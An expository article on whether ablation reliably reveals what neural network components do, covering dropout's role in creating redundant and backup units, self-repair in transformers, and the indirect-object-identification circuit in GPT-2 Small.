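# Dropout, self-repair and the reliability of ablation in neural network interpretability

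## What ablation, activation patching and dropout do

Ablation is a way to find out what a part of a neural network does by removing it and measuring how the network's behavior changes. Neuroscientists have long studied brains in a similar way, by observing what an animal or a patient can no longer do after damage to one region. Ablation is one of the main tools of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers have to discover what each part contributes because nobody designs the parts individually. Instead, training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good.

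Ablation removes part of a network to see how much the output changes. If the output gets much worse, the part mattered, but a small change doesn't reliably show that it didn't, because other parts may make up for the loss. In a building with two lifts, people can still get upstairs when one breaks down, even if both were carrying passengers before. Neural networks can have similar spare capacity. Some were also trained with parts missing, because a popular method called dropout switches off parts of a network at random while it learns.

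### The transformer as a running sum

Most research on this problem concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as the possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI). The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds more vectors to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it. The added vectors come from two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For example, a head working at the last word of a sentence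 gives each earlier token a weight, then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the stream at the last word. MLP layers work on each position separately, and each adds up the outputs of its neurons. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all, and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the final state of the stream at one position as a sum:

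r = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

Each C is the output of one component, and the vector that the token started with counts as a component too. To get from r to the logits, the model first normalises. It divides r by a scale factor S, which grows in proportion to the length of r. It then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W · (r / S)

Researchers usually fold the remaining details of the normalisation step into W.

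Because r is a sum, each logit is nearly a sum too. If S is fixed, each component contributes a separate amount to the logit, and a researcher can measure these amounts without removing anything. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this layer by layer in *The Hydra Effect* for 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the right continuation is "baseball". One attention layer might add 0.5 to the logit for "baseball" while an MLP layer subtracts 0.1. The logit isn't exactly a sum because every component affects the length of r, so removing one changes the divisor S for all the others.

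### What goes in place of a removed component

Researchers ablate a component by running the model up to that point, replacing the component's output with another value, and continuing the computation from there. The choice of replacement value affects the result more than one might expect.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, so the component adds nothing to the residual stream. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces its use on attention heads to Michel and colleagues, who tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT in 2019 and found that most contributed little. Zeroing also removes output that doesn't depend on the text. For example, a head might add roughly the same vector on every input, plus a smaller part that varies with the text. The later layers were trained with the constant part always present. Zero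 ablation removes both parts, so some of the harm it does may come from losing the constant part.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes only what varies between inputs. Kadem and Zheng note that mean ablation lowers the risk of producing activations (numbers the network computes on the way to its output) that never occur in normal operation. Some risk remains because the average may not resemble any of the outputs used to compute it.

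Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input, usually one picked at random. This keeps the output realistic for that component and removes its information about the current text. It also brings in information about the other input, so the result depends on which input is picked. For this reason, McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 alternative prompts. The ablated layer's contribution fell to about zero on average, but it varied a good deal between replacements.

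Even when the replacement values are realistic, the network as a whole may be in a state that no input could produce, because one component behaves as if it had received a different text from the others. Rushing and Nanda consider this problem inherent to ablation. They also measured how the three methods change the scale factor S, using one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and the 2% of tokens on which that head contributed most to the correct answer. Zero ablation reduced S on all of those tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% of them and resample ablation on 90.66%. Because the stream is divided by S, a smaller S magnifies whatever is left in it, so the remaining components count for slightly more even if none of them behaves differently.

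Activation patching is the same operation with a carefully chosen second input. A researcher might run the Honus Wagner prompt and a matching prompt about a basketball player, then repeat the first run with one component's output taken from the second. If the logit for "baseball" falls and the one for "basketball" rises, that component was carrying information about which athlete, or which sport, the text concerned. Patching removes only the difference between the two prompts and preserves what they share, such as the grammar and the general subject of sport. A well-matched pair can make that difference quite narrow. Researchers repeat the test across many components to assemble a circuit, the subset of components they believe carries out a particular behaviour.

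### Direct and total effect

When a researcher overwrites one component, every later component receives a changed residual stream and may change its own output in turn. This gives two different ways of measuring what the removal did. McGrath and colleagues define both in the notation of causal inference. Let Y(x) be the output of interest on an input x, say the logit for "baseball". Let Z be the component and z′ the replacement value. The expression do(Z = z′) means that someone forces Z to take the value z′, whatever the network would have computed by itself. The total effect of the replacement is then

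TE = Y(x | do(Z = z′)) − Y(x)

and everything downstream of Z is free to react. The direct effect is

DE = Y(x | do(Z = z′, M = m(x))) − Y(x)

where M stands for all the other components and m(x) for the values they take in the ordinary run on x. Freezing them means that the change in Z can reach the output only through Z's own term in the sum.

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Researchers can read the direct effect from the residual stream, but with the opposite sign. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit, the direct effect of zeroing it is −0.5. In practice, people drop the minus sign and say the head has a direct effect of 0.5.

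Rushing and Nanda give a small example in which the two measures differ. A head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token, yet ablating it lowers that token's logit by only 0.2. To fill in the picture, suppose the logit stands at 3.0 in the intact network, with 0.5 coming from the head and 2.5 from everything else. Zero the head and freeze the rest, and the logit drops to 2.5. Zero the head and let the rest react, and it settles at 2.8. Changes after the head must have made up the difference, which is the quantity that Rushing and Nanda call self-repair:

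self-repair = TE − DE = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

A researcher who had only the ablation result would estimate the head's contribution at 0.2, and one who had only read the residual stream would estimate it at 0.5. The 0.3 difference is a net figure that includes any change in S. One later component's contribution may have risen by 0.4 while another's fell by 0.1, so you can't tell from the total where the repair came from.

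A component's total effect can also be much larger than its direct effect. An early attention head may add almost nothing directly to any logit but supply information that many later components use. McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of their model. Ablating such a head reveals an influence that can't be read off the residual stream. However, McGrath and colleagues' measurements went against their initial expectation that a component's total effect would be at least as large as its direct effect. Cases like the early head make that expectation natural, because removing a component takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later components that depend on it.

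### Dropout

Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) to reduce overfitting, which happens when a network fits the accidents of its training data and then does badly on new data. They thought part of the problem was co-adaptation, where a unit is helpful only in combination with several other specific units. Dropout randomly removes units during training, so each unit has to be useful alongside whichever others remain. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the idea with an analogy to conspiracies, in which ten plots of five people each will probably cause more havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly.

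The algorithm is short. PyTorch's *Dropout* page, part of the manual for a widely used programming library, gives the version now in common use. The developer picks a rate p, say 0.1. At each training step the program draws a random mask value m for every activation h that dropout covers: 0 with probability p, and 1 otherwise. In place of h it passes on

h′ = m × h / (1 − p)

The program then computes the error and adjusts the weights as usual, except that the adjustment runs only through the activations that were not dropped. It draws a new mask for the next step. After training, the developer turns dropout off, and every h passes through unchanged.

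Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average input to the next layer the same during training as after it. With p at 0.1, the next layer receives h / 0.9 nine times out of ten and zero the tenth time, which averages to h. Without the correction, later layers would get larger inputs on average after training than during it. Srivastava and colleagues instead shrank the weights after training, and they point out that the two procedures are equivalent with suitable settings. They also use p for the probability of keeping a unit, while PyTorch uses it for the probability of dropping one.

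A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible masks, so training with dropout amounts to training a collection of 2ⁿ thinned networks that share weights, though most of them are never sampled. The full network approximates their average. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and had to average about 50 sampled thinned networks to match the full network's accuracy. On the same data, dropout reduced the error rate from about 1.60% for the best comparable network without it to 1.35%, and further refinements brought it below 1%. Training with dropout typically took two to three times as long.

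Dropout closely resembles zero ablation applied during training. But unlike ablation, dropout scales up the remaining values to compensate, and in a transformer it usually zeroes scattered values instead of whole components. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, applied dropout to the output of each attention or MLP layer just before that output was added to the residual stream. At a rate of 0.1, this zeroes about a tenth of the values in a layer's output and practically never removes an entire head.

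Some variants of dropout add noise instead of removing units, and others remove larger parts of the network. Srivastava and colleagues also tried multiplying each activation by Gaussian noise centered on one, and found that this worked as well as dropout or slightly better. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) describes a training procedure that skips a random subset of layers for each small batch of examples, and *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) reports that networks trained this way tolerate skipped layers afterwards. In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) applied layer dropout to transformers so that users could delete layers from the finished model. A transformer trained without layer dropout performed poorly when they deleted its layers. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) lists a version that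 drops whole attention heads among the structured variants.

### Which language models used it

The first transformers were trained with dropout. *Attention Is All You Need* used a rate of 0.1 for its base model and 0.3 for its big one, except for the English-French version, which used 0.1. Without dropout, the base model's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 25.8 to 24.6 on English-to-German translation. *BERT* (2018) reports a rate of 0.1 on all layers. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a popular library of models, gives a default rate of 0.1 for GPT-2, applied to the initial vectors, the attention weights and what the layers add to the residual stream.

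Many later large models are trained without dropout. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) note that Meta reports no dropout for its open LLaMA models. They explain that large models now commonly go through their training text only once and so have little opportunity to overfit. BERT, by contrast, went over its 3.3 billion words about 40 times. The models that Liu and colleagues trained themselves also did better without dropout. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) likewise set dropout to zero, because both its transformer and its LSTM, an older type of language network, performed considerably better that way. The 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, which followed the recipe of DeepMind's Chinchilla, was trained without dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout.

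### The question and three answers

Researchers studying GPT-2 Small had earlier found backup heads, which are attention heads that do more when other heads are removed, and they suspected that dropout caused them. This raises the more general question of what a researcher can conclude about a component's role in the intact network when removing it changes little.

One answer is that a network trained with dropout has learned to work without any given part, so ablation understates what its parts do, and results from networks trained without this kind of noise deserve more trust. Others think the origin of the backups doesn't matter. Models trained without dropout also compensate for removed components, so on this view, a small effect from a single ablation in any network is weak evidence that the component is unimportant. A third answer is that an ablation correctly measures the total effect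 of one particular replacement on one particular set of inputs, and errors arise when someone uses the result to answer a different question, such as how much the component contributes while everything else is still in place.

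## The case that training noise makes ablation misleading

The argument is that removing one unit from a network trained with dropout repeats a kind of damage that the weights have already adapted to. On this view, the output barely changes because the network has learned to work with units missing, so the small change doesn't show that the unit was idle.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) explicitly draw this conclusion in *Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, a review of interpretability methods for networks that read DNA. They say dropout leads several neurons to learn the same feature of a sequence, so a small change after one neuron is removed needn't mean that the neuron had little importance. They also give a less convincing mathematical argument. They start from two neurons whose removal would change the output in the same way, and infer that removing either would hardly change it. That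 doesn't follow, because both changes could be large. If two people are carrying a sofa, for example, it falls when either lets go. A better argument starts from the error that dropout training minimises.

### How dropout rewards shared work

Suppose n units all carry the same signal, x = 1, and the correct output is 1. The output is the sum of the units' contributions. Dropout masks each unit independently with probability p.

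Let aᵢ be the contribution of unit i when dropout is off. The usual rescaling by 1 − p keeps the unit's average contribution at aᵢ during training, but the contribution now varies from step to step, with a variance of qaᵢ², where q = p/(1 − p). Because the masks are independent, the variances add up, and the expected squared error is

E = (1 − Σaᵢ)² + q Σaᵢ²

The first term is the error that the network would make without dropout. The second is the cost of relying on units that may be missing. For any given total, the sum of squares is smallest when all units contribute equally: one unit contributing 1 gives a sum of 1, two contributing 0.5 give 0.5, and four contributing 0.25 give 0.25. Setting every aᵢ to the same value a and minimising E gives

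a = 1/(n + q) and E = q/(n + q)

At p = 0.1, q is about 0.111, and the numbers come out as follows.

| Units sharing the signal | Least expected squared error | Contribution of each unit | Output after removing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.243 | 0.730 |
| 11 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.900 |

Adding copies always reduces the error, but each new copy reduces it by less than the last. Suppose a researcher counts the network's answer as correct when the output is above 0.5. With four units, removing any one leaves the output at 0.730 and the accuracy unchanged. Each unit therefore looks dispensable, but removing two lowers the output to 0.486, below the threshold, and removing all four makes the network fail completely.

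This is not self-repair, because the three remaining units do exactly what they did before, so the total effect of removing the fourth equals its direct effect. The ablation correctly measures that unit's contribution, which is only a quarter of the total. The mistake is to conclude that the signal is unimportant, or that the network must compute the answer somewhere else.

The result also holds when the signal is more than a single number. In *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization*, Cavazza, Lane and colleagues (2017) proved the same identity for any network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. The expected error under dropout equals the ordinary error plus a penalty, weighted by the same q, on the squared strength of each unit's path from input to output. Replacing every unit with two weaker copies that together compute the same thing halves the penalty, and repeating the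 step drives it towards zero. Cavazza and colleagues regarded this as a defect, since they had hoped that dropout would keep the number of units small, and proposed raising the dropout rate as the network grows.

If the number of units is fixed, the penalty evens out their influence. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) showed in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* that at the best attainable solution for such a network, every hidden unit has the same strength, defined as the size of its incoming weights times the size of its outgoing weights. They write that dropout favours "hidden nodes with limited overall influence rather than a few important ones". This comes close to describing a network in which ablating one unit at a time reveals nothing. But two equally strong units can carry different information, and removing one then loses something that the other can't supply.

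### How dropout rewards dormant backups

Two units can achieve a much lower expected error if one backs up the other than if they share the work. The first outputs the full 1 whenever it is present, and the second outputs 1 only when the first is missing. (This ignores the rescaling by 1 − p, which only complicates the arithmetic.) The output is then wrong only when dropout masks both units, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.1 the expected error is 0.01, compared with 0.053 for two units that share the work. Matching 0.01 by sharing takes eleven units.

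The arrangement requires the second unit to detect the loss of the first unit's output. Two units in the same layer can't do this, because dropout draws their masks independently and neither receives the other's output. A unit in a later layer can, if it receives both the original signal x and the first unit's output h₁. It might compute max(0, x − h₁), which, when x is 1, gives 0 if the first unit delivers 1 and 1 if it delivers nothing. A transformer makes this easy, because the residual stream can carry both the original signal and the first unit's output if they lie in different directions.

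Single ablations mislead here in a way that they don't when units share the work. If a researcher removes the first unit, the backup takes over, and the total effect is about zero even though the direct effect was 1. Removing the backup instead changes nothing, because it was inactive. Someone testing one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. The backup's result is accurate for the intact network, where the backup does nothing, but the first unit's result is misleading because that unit was doing all the work.

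The derivation applies to units that dropout removes whole, which seldom happens to attention heads in language models. A head that loses a tenth of its output values still passes on most of its information, so a backup would help less. Dropout on the attention weights comes closer to removing the head, because it can cut the head off from the one word it was attending to. Experiments on language models trained with and without dropout are needed to determine whether this is enough to produce backup heads.

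### What happens to units in trained networks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran a direct test on AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. They trained it to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, then removed the units of a layer one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on each kind of place. A unit is a channel, which responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image.

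Even in the standard network, removing a unit reduced overall accuracy by less than 1%, with the damage concentrated in a few classes. Removing a fifth-layer unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%.

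Zhou and colleagues then trained a second version with dropout on the channels of the fifth layer, masking half of them at each step. Both versions had ordinary dropout in the fully connected layers, so the comparison isolates the effect of noise in the fifth layer. For every unit in that layer, the worst loss on any class became much smaller, though the network was 2% less accurate overall. The derivation predicts this result when units share work, and it predicts a large effect at this dropout rate. With p = 0.5, q equals 1, and a single unit would leave an expected error of 0.5. The gain from spreading the work is far larger than at the rate of 0.1 common in transformers, so the size of the effect in AlexNet isn't a guide to its size in GPT-2.

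Zhou and colleagues also counted interpretable units, meaning units whose activity coincides with image regions that people have labelled with a concept, such as a bed or a wheel. Channel dropout greatly reduced their number, so the second network doesn't seem to contain a bed detector whose importance the ablation missed. The information about beds is spread over many units, none of which is a bed detector. An ablation that finds no important unit is then correct about that network. The habit of looking for important units is misleading, and it would also mislead a researcher who looked at the units' activity instead of removing them.

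The fourth layer had no dropout in either version, but removing its units did more damage in the network trained with dropout in the fifth layer. Zhou and colleagues call this compensation. Training noise apparently moved the dependence on single units from the fifth layer to the fourth. A researcher who compared the two layers by ablation would rank them differently in the two networks, although both perform the same task nearly equally well. However, the comparison covers only one architecture and one dropout rate, and it tested units in a convolutional network, not the heads and MLP layers of a transformer.

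Smaller effects could come from redundancy or from units that each do a small and different part of the job. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured redundancy itself. This was practical because their networks were small, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Some learned COPY, which repeats the first of two binary inputs, and others learned XOR, which indicates whether the two inputs differ. The dropout rates were 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

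Their measure splits the information that a pair of neurons carries about the next layer into three kinds. Redundant information is available from either neuron alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. XOR is the standard example of synergy, because one input alone gives no information about the output. For both tasks, redundancy in the hidden layers rose as the dropout rate increased.

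Proca and colleagues then removed neurons one after another from the trained networks. Higher dropout rates let the networks lose more of their least synergistic neurons before performance suffered. With dropout, COPY networks kept working until more than half of the neurons were gone. But XOR networks trained with dropout were still highly sensitive to losing their most synergistic neurons. Losing a neuron that is useful only in combination with others spoils the whole combination, and a copy of one neuron helps little unless the others survive too.

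This limits the claim that noise makes every unit look unimportant. Noise dilutes or hides the importance of units whose information is easy to duplicate. When a task forces the network to combine several sources of information, ablating single units can still reveal ones that matter. It's hard to know how much of a language model resembles COPY and how much resembles XOR, and we can't find out from a network of twenty hidden neurons. But by this argument, a small ablation effect in a dropout-trained network may be a false negative, while noise gives little reason to doubt a large one.

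### Depth, error correction and the number of features

Depth strengthens the incentive for redundancy. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a network with dropout as a noisy channel, like a telephone line that loses part of every message. Let C be the amount of information that a layer can carry without noise and D the fraction of neurons that dropout erases. If the network stores everything just once, each layer loses a further fraction D, and after N layers the usable capacity is about

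C(1 − D)ᴺ

If the network stores its information redundantly, each layer can reconstruct what the previous mask erased before passing it on. The usable capacity then stays at about

C(1 − D)

however many layers there are. With D = 0.1 and twelve layers, the network keeps 28% of its capacity without error correction and 90% with it. A layer that reconstructs what dropout erased should also be able to reconstruct some of what a researcher erases. This is the theoretical case for expecting self-repair in deep networks trained with noise, as opposed to the mere dilution that a single layer allows.

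Marshall and Kirchner tested the prediction on an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, in this case small photographs. They varied the dropout rate and measured how the neurons' activity was spread over independent directions. In a redundant network, the neurons' activities are strongly correlated, so a few directions account for most of the variation. Higher dropout rates generally moved the network towards this pattern. This evidence is indirect, because correlated activity shows that neurons carry overlapping information but not that later layers use it to compensate for lost neurons. They also found some redundancy in an autoencoder trained without dropout, particularly in its early and late layers.

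Networks often represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping patterns of activity, which researchers call superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that dropout reduces superposition, even though it spreads each feature over more neurons. Redundancy takes up space, which leaves less room for other features. The result at first seems to favour interpretability, because superposition is one reason why single neurons are hard to interpret.

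They trained small networks, 16 to 128 neurons wide, on three tasks at once. Each task was to say whether a group of four bits contained an odd or an even number of ones. To count features, they first trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity of a layer down into components that are rarely active together. They then computed each component's share pᵢ of the total activity and combined the shares into an effective number of features,

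F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is 10 when ten components are equally active, and close to 1 when one of the ten accounts for nearly all of the activity. As Bereska and colleagues raised the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9, F fell steadily, by up to half, and it fell most in the narrowest networks.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that if every feature has to occupy several neurons to survive the noise, fewer features fit into the layer, and training drops the less useful ones. Wide networks have spare capacity and lose fewer features. The researchers call the finding preliminary, and accuracy fell along with the number of features, so some features may be missing because the network had learned the task less well. The LessWrong post *superposition and dropout* reports a similar tendency in toy models, except when features differ in importance and are often active. This tendency is plausible because tightly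 packed features tolerate little disturbance, and dropout often disturbs features spread over several neurons. At a dropout rate of p, the probability that a training step drops none of a feature's n neurons is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is only 66% for four neurons at a rate of 0.1.

A network trained with noise may have fewer features to explain, but each one is harder to remove by ablation because it is spread across several neurons. A neuron may also encode parts of several features, so removing it damages each of them only slightly.

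### Whether protection stops at the trained rate

If dropout makes a network tolerate missing units, the tolerance should depend on the dropout rate. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, argue that it should end soon after the fraction of units removed exceeds that rate. A network can become robust to dropout by copying the information in one unit to several others, but training encourages only the minimum number of copies that the dropout rate requires. If ablation removes a larger fraction of units than dropout did, the network should again depend heavily on the ones that remain.

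Morcos and colleagues tested this with networks of two hidden layers that classified handwritten digits, using dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels, while others learned random labels, which they could only memorise. The researchers then removed more and more units in random order and recorded accuracy on the training images.

Up to the trained rate, both kinds of network lost almost no accuracy. The networks trained on random labels began to fail soon after that, as the argument predicts, but those trained on true labels tolerated removals well past the trained rate. Among the networks with true labels, those trained at a rate of 0.1 were about as robust as those trained at 0.3.

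The random-label result supports the view that noise produces a specific amount of tolerance. Memorising arbitrary labels uses up a network's capacity, leaving little for copies, so training makes only as many as are needed. The earlier derivation doesn't limit capacity, so its error keeps falling as copies are added. The true-label result is harder to reconcile with this view, because tripling the dropout rate should have made a visible difference if noise were the main source of tolerance. A simpler explanation is that recognising digits takes only a small part of the network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is rarely essential whatever the dropout rate. Morcos and colleagues found support for this when they compared networks without varying dropout. Networks trained on true labels tolerated removals better than those trained on partly random labels. Among 200 image classifiers with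 identical designs and data, the five that did best on new images also tolerated removals better than the five that did worst.

Neither half of the experiment applies directly to language models. They learn from text with a lot of real structure, which puts them closer to the true-label case, but they also have far more to store than a digit classifier, which makes capacity scarcer.

### Redundancy without dropout

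Other ordinary parts of training can also spread work over several units, so critics of the noise explanation can fairly ask what dropout adds. The most obvious candidate is weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that training adjusts only the outgoing weights in the derivation above. With x = 1, those weights are the contributions aᵢ, and weight decay of strength λ adds λΣaᵢ² to the error. This is the dropout penalty with λ in place of q, so weight decay would divide the work in the same way without any noise.

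The equivalence disappears when training also adjusts the incoming weights, as it normally does. A unit with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1 contributes 1 to the output, and its squared weights sum to 2. If two units whose weights are all 0.707 replace it, each contributes 0.5, so the output is the same, and the four squared weights still sum to 2. The weight decay penalty is therefore unchanged, but the dropout penalty falls from q to q/2, so only dropout favors copies. Mianjy and colleagues give the general version for linear networks. Mixing the hidden units by a rotation changes neither the ordinary error nor the weight decay penalty, but it does change the dropout penalty, which is lowest when the units are equally strong.

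Dropout training also differs from weight decay in being insensitive to the scale of the input features, as *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) notes. If a developer multiplies a feature by ten, the network can divide the matching weight by ten. This keeps the unit's contribution and the dropout penalty the same but reduces the weight decay penalty. So a developer can't reproduce the effect of dropout just by choosing the right amount of weight decay.

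Gradient descent itself is a more serious alternative explanation, because neurons in networks that start from small weights often come to respond to the same combination of inputs without any dropout. In *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) called this condensation and tested whether dropout adds to it. They chose starting weights large enough that ordinary training barely changes them and condensation doesn't normally occur. In networks of 1,000 hidden neurons fitting a simple curve, dropout gathered the neurons into a few groups of near-copies, while training without it left them responding to many different combinations of inputs.

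A small example in their paper shows why. Two neurons' outputs must add up to a target pattern over the training examples. Each neuron can also output something extra without changing the ordinary error, as long as the other cancels it. But the dropout penalty counts each neuron's output separately, so the extra parts increase the penalty even when they cancel. The solution with the smallest penalty has both neurons producing only the target pattern. The equal-strength result established only that dropout gives the neurons similar weight, but this example shows that, under these conditions, it also gives them the same content.

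Zhang and Xu also tested whether the randomness of ordinary training causes condensation. They trained on only two examples at a time, which makes the steps of gradient descent very erratic, and found no significant condensation. When they removed the random masks and added the dropout penalty directly to the error, the neurons condensed as they had under dropout. Neurons in ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, also had fewer distinct directions when the network was trained with dropout.

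This answers the claim that dropout is irrelevant, but ablating one unit at a time can still mislead in networks trained without dropout. Small starting weights can produce near-copies of units without any noise. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using its average and spread over a batch of examples, also changes how much damage removals do. Morcos and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust to removals than those trained without it, and Zhou and colleagues found that it reduced the class-specific damage from removing single units. A dropout rate of zero therefore rules out only one cause of redundancy, and researchers still have to test for the others.

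## The case that backups mislead ablation whatever their origin

Suppose a researcher removes a component, sees little change and concludes that the component does little. This conclusion assumes that removing an important component would have harmed the output. That assumption is false whenever another part of the network can take over the work, however it gained that ability. The ability may come from dropout or small starting weights. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* that it can also come from the training text itself, when separate passages give evidence about the same hidden topic.

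### The circuit for indirect objects

The founding example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so they called the task indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as the information that a name should come next, leaves this difference unchanged. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

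A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that carry out most of this procedure. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" or to the word after it, and so detect that the name is a repeat. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads, called name movers, away from "John". The name movers attend to earlier names and copy whatever they attend to into the output. Because of the steering, they mostly copy "Mary".

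The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and position within the layer. Wang and colleagues found them by path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another sentence, but only along routes that reach the logits without passing through another attention head. This comes close to measuring the head's direct effect. They also used a head's weights to compute what it would write if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that the name movers copy names, and it doesn't depend on ablation.

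### A knockout that cost 5%

Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three known ones at once. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, so the heads' output still indicated that a name was due but not which name. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though it should have collapsed if these heads did nearly all the copying.

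They then repeated the path patching in the damaged model. Heads that had previously helped only slightly were now the main contributors, and the researchers named eight of them backup name movers. They acknowledge that this number is somewhat arbitrary, since they kept every head that had no other role in the circuit and an effect above 2%. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one follows the subject of the clause. It's hard to see this mixed group as a set of spare name movers. Some of the recovery also came from heads that normally make the right name less likely, including 10.7, a head that suppresses copying. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether backups switch on at all.

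Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused the backups and called for more research. Others have since tested the guess, but backups can mislead ablation whatever the tests show. Even when researchers removed three heads with a well-supported function together, the heads looked almost dispensable.

The MLP layers gave a similar result. Removing any one of the eleven MLP layers after the first left the model good at the task, but removing all eleven lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model preferred "John" on average. Backups would explain this, as would small contributions from each layer or general damage from removing so much at once, and removing layers one at a time doesn't show which explanation is right.

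### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

If backups can hide a component, researchers need a way to check that a proposed circuit leaves nothing out. Wang and colleagues offered three criteria. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference when only the heads in X work normally and mean ablation removes the rest.

Faithfulness requires the circuit alone to perform about as well as the model, so the gap between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. For the 26-head circuit the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score of 3.56.

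A toy model shows how a faithful explanation can be incomplete. Suppose a model contains two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, and combines their results with OR, so it gets the answer right if either one does. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only C₁ leaves out half of the mechanism. Similarly, in GPT-2 Small, a stripped-down circuit without the backups or the heads that oppose the right name came within 0.1 of the full model, so testing faithfulness alone would not have revealed that the backups were missing.

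Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike under damage. For every set K of components in the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where ∖K means "with K removed". In the toy model, take C₁ as the proposed circuit and let K be all of C₁. Nothing remains of the circuit, but the model still has C₂ and answers correctly, so the gap is large and C₁ fails.

Minimality requires every component to earn its place. The obvious test is to remove each component v by itself and see whether performance drops, but in the toy model every component would fail that test, because the other circuit covers for it. Wang and colleagues therefore asked only that there be some set K of other components whose prior removal makes v important:

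|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

should be large for at least one K. With C₂ gone, each part of C₁ becomes essential, so the combined circuit passes.

All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low. Each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of K. The score also ignores the direction of the change. With heads 9.9 and 10.0 already removed from the circuit, removing 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Taken alone, that result makes 9.6, a name mover, appear to hinder the task.

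Completeness is much harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues first tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and found small gaps. They then searched for sets with large gaps, building K one head at a time and adding whichever of ten random candidates widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of 3.56 (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). The two quantities in the formula differ only in whether the heads outside the circuit are working, so those heads must account for the gap. The sets followed no obvious pattern. For example, one combined two name movers, two heads that help locate the repeated name, and one head that attends to the previous word.

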